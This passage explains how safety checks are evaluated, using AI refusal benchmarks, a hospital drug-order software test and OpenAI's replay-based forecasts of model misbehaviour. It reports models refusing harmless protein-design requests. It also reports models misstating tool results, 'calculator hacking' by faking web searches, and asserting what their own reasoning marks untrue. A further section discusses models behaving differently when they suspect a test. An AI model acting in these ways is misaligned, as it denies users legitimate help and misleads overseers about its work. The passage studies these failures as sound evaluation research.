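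A common summary score is Youden's J, the share of dangerous cases that the system flags minus the share of harmless cases that it flags. A perfect system scores 1. A system that flags every case scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flags no cases scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Weidener and colleagues used this method on 19 language models in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three requests. The three requests in each set describe the same protein-design task, such as designing a molecule that binds to a given protein. The first request uses a harmless human protein, the second uses a protein from a germ that needs careful handling, and the third uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. They also wrote 15 separate requests that any safe model should refuse. The table gives the refusal rates of four models, along with J, which is calculated from the requests about the harmless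 and the most dangerous proteins.

| | Requests to refuse | Most dangerous proteins | Harmless proteins | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2.6** | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 |

A test with only the 15 requests in the first column would give the first three models the same perfect score. Kimi K2.6 earned it by refusing almost everything, while Grok 4.20 helped with nearly all the harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all the requests about the most dangerous proteins and only 32.9% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice that share of the harmless requests, with no improvement on the dangerous ones.

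J rewards refusing the requests about dangerous proteins, even though those requests describe legitimate research and refusing them isn't clearly right. The results also apply to each company's whole service, including any filters around the model, and cover only one narrow field.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a broader and more recent measurement with very different results. It covers harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them when used without extra instructions, and 0.34% on the company's chat website. On a parallel set of harmful requests, it avoided giving harmful help in 94.7% of cases without extra instructions and 99.5% on the website. The website's instructions therefore made the model safer on harmful requests but slightly increased needless refusals.

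Anthropic ran these tests without the additional filters that it uses in the public product, and says that the filters still block some harmless cybersecurity work. The filters can greatly increase refusals. By Anthropic's measure, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused only 0.59% of harmless requests on the chat website. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when it ran the released product. The two sets of questions differ, so the filters may not explain the whole gap. The test with the filters on is the relevant one for a biologist deciding whether to use the product.

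Evaluators must also choose how to score refusals. When Fable 5's filters blocked a question, an older model could answer instead. Vals AI published two sets of scores. One includes the older model's answers and so measures what a customer receives. The other counts every refusal as a failure, which measures what Fable 5 itself contributes.

Matched harmless cases are deliberately confusing, so a system will usually raise more false alarms on them than in everyday use. The hospital therefore has to estimate its yearly number of false alarms from the ordinary sample. If the order-checker raises an alarm for 5% of the matched harmless orders, the hospital shouldn't expect 50,000 false alarms from the million orders it handles in a year.

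## Do results on injected scenarios predict what happens in use?

Even when scenarios are realistic and scored correctly, testers may not know whether the results predict what happens in use. To find out, someone has to count failures in use and compare them with the results. Researchers have done this for a national test of American hospital software, which resembles the order-checker test with its 200 injected orders, and for OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new language model will misbehave.

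### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, has included a test of order-entry software in its voluntary yearly survey since 2008. Hospital staff download 10 to 14 fictitious patients, each with an age, diagnoses and laboratory results, and admit them to the hospital's live computer system. A clinician then orders the test drugs and records whether the software gives a warning or blocks the order. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which patients suffered injuries or died, according to Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*.

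The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) lists eight categories and gives examples:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| **Inappropriate combinations** | Two similar sedatives, clonazepam and lorazepam |
| **Excessive dose** | Ten times the proper dose of the heart drug digoxin |
| **Wrong route** | Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into a vein |
| **Diagnosis** | A non-selective beta-blocker for a patient with asthma |
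| **Age** | Diazepam for a patient over 65 |
| **Laboratory results** | The antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a patient with severe kidney failure |
| **Monitoring** | Warfarin, for which the software should prompt the doctor to order blood tests |
| **Excessive alerts** | Two blood-pressure drugs, hydrochlorothiazide and captopril, which should not trigger a warning |

The last category consists of nuisance orders, low-priority combinations that shouldn't interrupt a doctor. If the software warns about them, the hospital's results list them. A separate check uses orders that should produce no warning. A hospital that fails this check gets the public label "Incomplete Evaluation" and can't retake the test for 120 days, so it can't do well by reporting an alarm for every order.

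The overall score is the number of correct warnings divided by the number of test orders that the hospital could enter. Suppose a test has 50 dangerous orders, the hospital doesn't stock the drugs in five of them, and the software warns about 30 of the rest. The score is 30/45, or 67%. Orders still count if the software has no alerts of the type they test. According to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the current standard if its staff enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer and it scores at least 60%, so it can pass even if its software misses four in ten of the dangerous test orders.

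### Scores from 2008 to the present

The Leapfrog Group (2010) published the first results, for 214 hospitals. On average, the software missed half of the routine dangerous orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Nearly all the hospitals did better after they adjusted their systems and ran the test again.

Classen and colleagues followed the scores for ten years. They separated basic checks, such as whether a patient is allergic to a drug, from advanced ones, most of which also require the patient's age, diagnoses or laboratory results.

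| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **All dangerous orders** | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| **Basic checks** | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| **Advanced checks** | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| **Best category (allergies)** | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| **Worst category in 2009 (diagnosis)** | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812 over this period, so the two averages describe different groups. Hospitals also volunteer for the test, and the researchers expect volunteers to be more interested in safety than other hospitals. If a hospital took the test twice in a year, the researchers kept the better score.

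*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024 and that recent overall scores are about 75%. The Leapfrog Group has changed the test's content and scoring since 2020, so the rise from 66% doesn't show exactly how much hospitals improved. For example, the test no longer covers allergy warnings because nearly every hospital had them, and that change alone would have lowered the average.

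Co and colleagues also checked whether a test of the software as sold predicts how it performs in a hospital. They tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that supplies the rules behind many hospitals' warnings. With every alert switched on, it scored 94%. In 2018, hospitals that used the same database averaged 65.7% on the same categories, with scores ranging from 24% to 100%. The gap was widest for drugs unsafe for older patients, where the database scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 22%.

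Hospitals choose which alerts to use, and their choices seem to explain most of the gap. A buyer who relied on the 94% would therefore have been badly misled about a typical hospital. But turning on every alert is not necessarily better. The categories in this comparison contain only dangerous orders, so they don't show how many needless warnings the full set would produce. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span.

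### Do higher scores mean fewer injuries?

Software that scores 66% may catch a different share of the dangerous orders doctors actually write, because the test doesn't contain each kind in its natural proportion. In 2018, the average scores were 98.4% for allergies and 33.2% for diagnosis. On a test with equal numbers of both, the software would score 66%. But if nine in ten of the real dangerous orders conflicted with a diagnosis and the rest with an allergy, it would catch only 40% of them. The score also doesn't account for doctors dismissing correct warnings.

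The most direct evidence on injuries comes from 1,000 adult admissions to five community hospitals between October 2008 and September 2010. Researchers compared each hospital's score with its rate of preventable adverse drug events, meaning drug injuries that better care could have avoided. The rate was 43% lower for every 5 points higher a hospital scored (95% confidence interval, 12% to 63%), or about four fewer injuries per 100 admissions.

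This association is strong, but it rests on only five hospitals. A hospital with good software may also have more pharmacists, better-trained nurses or healthier patients, and five hospitals are too few to separate these influences. Co and colleagues mention that scores also correlate with other public measures of hospital quality, as one would expect if well-run hospitals do well at everything.

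The association also looks too large to be the effect of warnings alone. If every 5 points prevented 43% of these injuries, the rise in average scores between 2009 and 2018 would have prevented almost three quarters of them. Yet in 2020 Classen and colleagues cited reports that drug safety problems were still unacceptably common. In the five hospitals, the researchers found no significant relationship between the score and a broader count that included both these injuries and errors that could have injured a patient. Warnings should reduce such errors too, so this weakens the case that warnings caused the difference in injuries, although the result may be due to chance.

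The Leapfrog Group tells employers that hospitals which pass the test and use computer ordering throughout are less likely to make ordering errors. Its evidence includes a study at a Boston hospital where computer ordering cut serious medication errors by 55%. The study supports buying the software, but it doesn't show that a hospital scoring 80% on the test is safer than one scoring 65%.

Hospitals' reactions to the results make the scores harder to interpret. AHRQ PSNet's *Association of hospital public quality reporting with electronic health record medication safety* (2021) summarises a study by Holmgren and Bates, in which hospitals that received negative feedback improved more. These hospitals may have made their systems safer in general or switched on only the kinds of alert the test covers. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders from a larger pool, which makes it hard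 to prepare for particular orders but not for whole categories.

A stronger study would follow many hospitals over time and check whether patients have fewer injuries after a hospital's score rises. Until such a study is done, the score is good evidence of whether certain warnings work, but it is only weakly informative about how many patients are harmed.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

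Instead of looking for a correlation, OpenAI forecast failure rates and later counted the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which the company published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details.
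2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next answer.
4. An automatic grader checks the answers for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a web search. The share of answers it flags for each kind is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

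For GPT-5.4, the forecast was that 25 per 100,000 answers would be flagged for hateful content, and the later count was 39. If the grader makes the same mistakes on replayed and real answers, the forecast can match the later rate even though both are wrong about how often hateful content occurs.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the rates don't cover all use.

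The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before they first looked at the real results. Their forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI already had a set of injected scenarios, called "Challenging Prompts", to compare with the replays. These are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine kinds of forbidden content. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one did, a developer might expect it to fail more often in use too.

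Three releases and nine kinds of content give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

Three of the prompts' six errors on large changes concern extremist content. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change, which the researchers counted as an error. Excluding extremism, the replays predicted 9 out of 10 large changes correctly and the prompts 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, a test that every version passes can't show that the newest one is worse.

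The replays also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The researchers' registered measure gives a forecast a higher penalty the less probable it made the observed count. On this measure, the replays were not better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average penalty was slightly higher. The table gives five of the results for GPT-5.4.

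| Flagged answers per 100,000 | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misstating or inventing tool results** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Helping with violent crime** | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| **Hateful content** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Stating as fact what its reasoning marks as untrue** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

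The replays predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. The first figure overstates how well the method works, because it covers only behaviours for which assuming no change was bound to be wrong, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

The replays gave better rate estimates than the Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content. The researchers made the prompts' estimates using the past relationship between each model's failures on the prompts and its failures in use. The replays' advantage was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers had corrected an error in the prompts' estimates after seeing the real results, so they don't treat the advantage as confirmed.

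### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate these two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Apart from chance, any difference between the rate in that replay and the real rate must come from the replay environment.

Suppose replaying old conversations gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, replaying new ones gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The change in traffic then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5, so the forecast of 10 is too low by a factor of 3. If the two errors went in opposite directions, they would partly cancel.

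The largest errors came mainly from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that software generated the replayed answers differently from the real service, a fault they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can look for such faults before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. But the result covers only a few closely related models, and a new product that attracts different users could change the traffic much more.

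Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search may return something different a month later, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do damage during the test. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulating model had no extra information, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

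Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With WildChat, the researchers could tell which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is useful to an outside auditor but far from decisive.

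### Can a model tell a replay from real use?

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.12% of replays and between 98.9% and 100% of each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests included programming tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions.

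The researchers also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of the deception scenarios. Replays therefore largely avoid the distortion that can arise when a model suspects a test and behaves differently. However, the researchers tested GPT-5.2 on replays of its own conversations. A newer model might notice that another model had written the earlier answers.

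The Challenging Prompts may have predicted less well because OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had failed on, and a new model may fail on different requests. The model recognizing that it was being tested probably doesn't explain the difference, since these prompts also come from real users.

### Looking for new kinds of failure

Replays can also reveal types of misbehaviour that aren't on the developers' list. An automatic audit searches the replayed answers for new types, and the researchers add any they find to the list before making their forecasts. In the period they studied, they knew of one significant new type in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A retrospective audit found this behaviour in the replays, so the researchers would have known about it before the release if they had run the audit then.

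For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release and found no new type. They had registered a calculation of what such a result would rule out, assuming that the audit always notices a type that occurs at least ten times and that there are at most ten new types. A type with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. For ten such types, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%, so the audit rules out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000 with 95% confidence.

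The weak point is the assumption that the audit always detects a type that occurs ten times. The evidence for this comes from one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they tested the audit. The audit might miss a subtler kind of deception even if it occurred hundreds of times.

### Why replay doesn't replace injection

Replaying ordinary conversations has the same limit as testing the order-checker on random orders. Williams and colleagues give the example that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures in that time. In its experiments, OpenAI couldn't expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement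 for" adversarial testing.

The researchers propose combining the two approaches in future versions. Testers would replay more of the conversations that are likely to cause misbehaviour, then correct for the oversampling with importance weights. Suppose an archive holds 10 million conversations, and a quick filter marks 1% of them as risky. Testers replay all 100,000 risky conversations and a random 100,000 of the rest. If the new model fails in 20 of the risky conversations and in none of the other replays, the estimated failure rate is 20 in 10 million, or 2 per million.

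But finding no failures in 100,000 ordinary conversations only means, by the rule of three, that the failure rate among them is probably below 30 per million. If the filter misses a dangerous kind of conversation, the true overall rate could therefore be about 16 times the estimate. Replaying more of the unmarked conversations would lower this bound but reduce the savings from the filter.

Oversampling also can't produce conversations that the archive lacks. If a new model can make bank transfers and the old one couldn't, few old conversations will contain a request that tests this ability, so testers would have to write those scenarios themselves.
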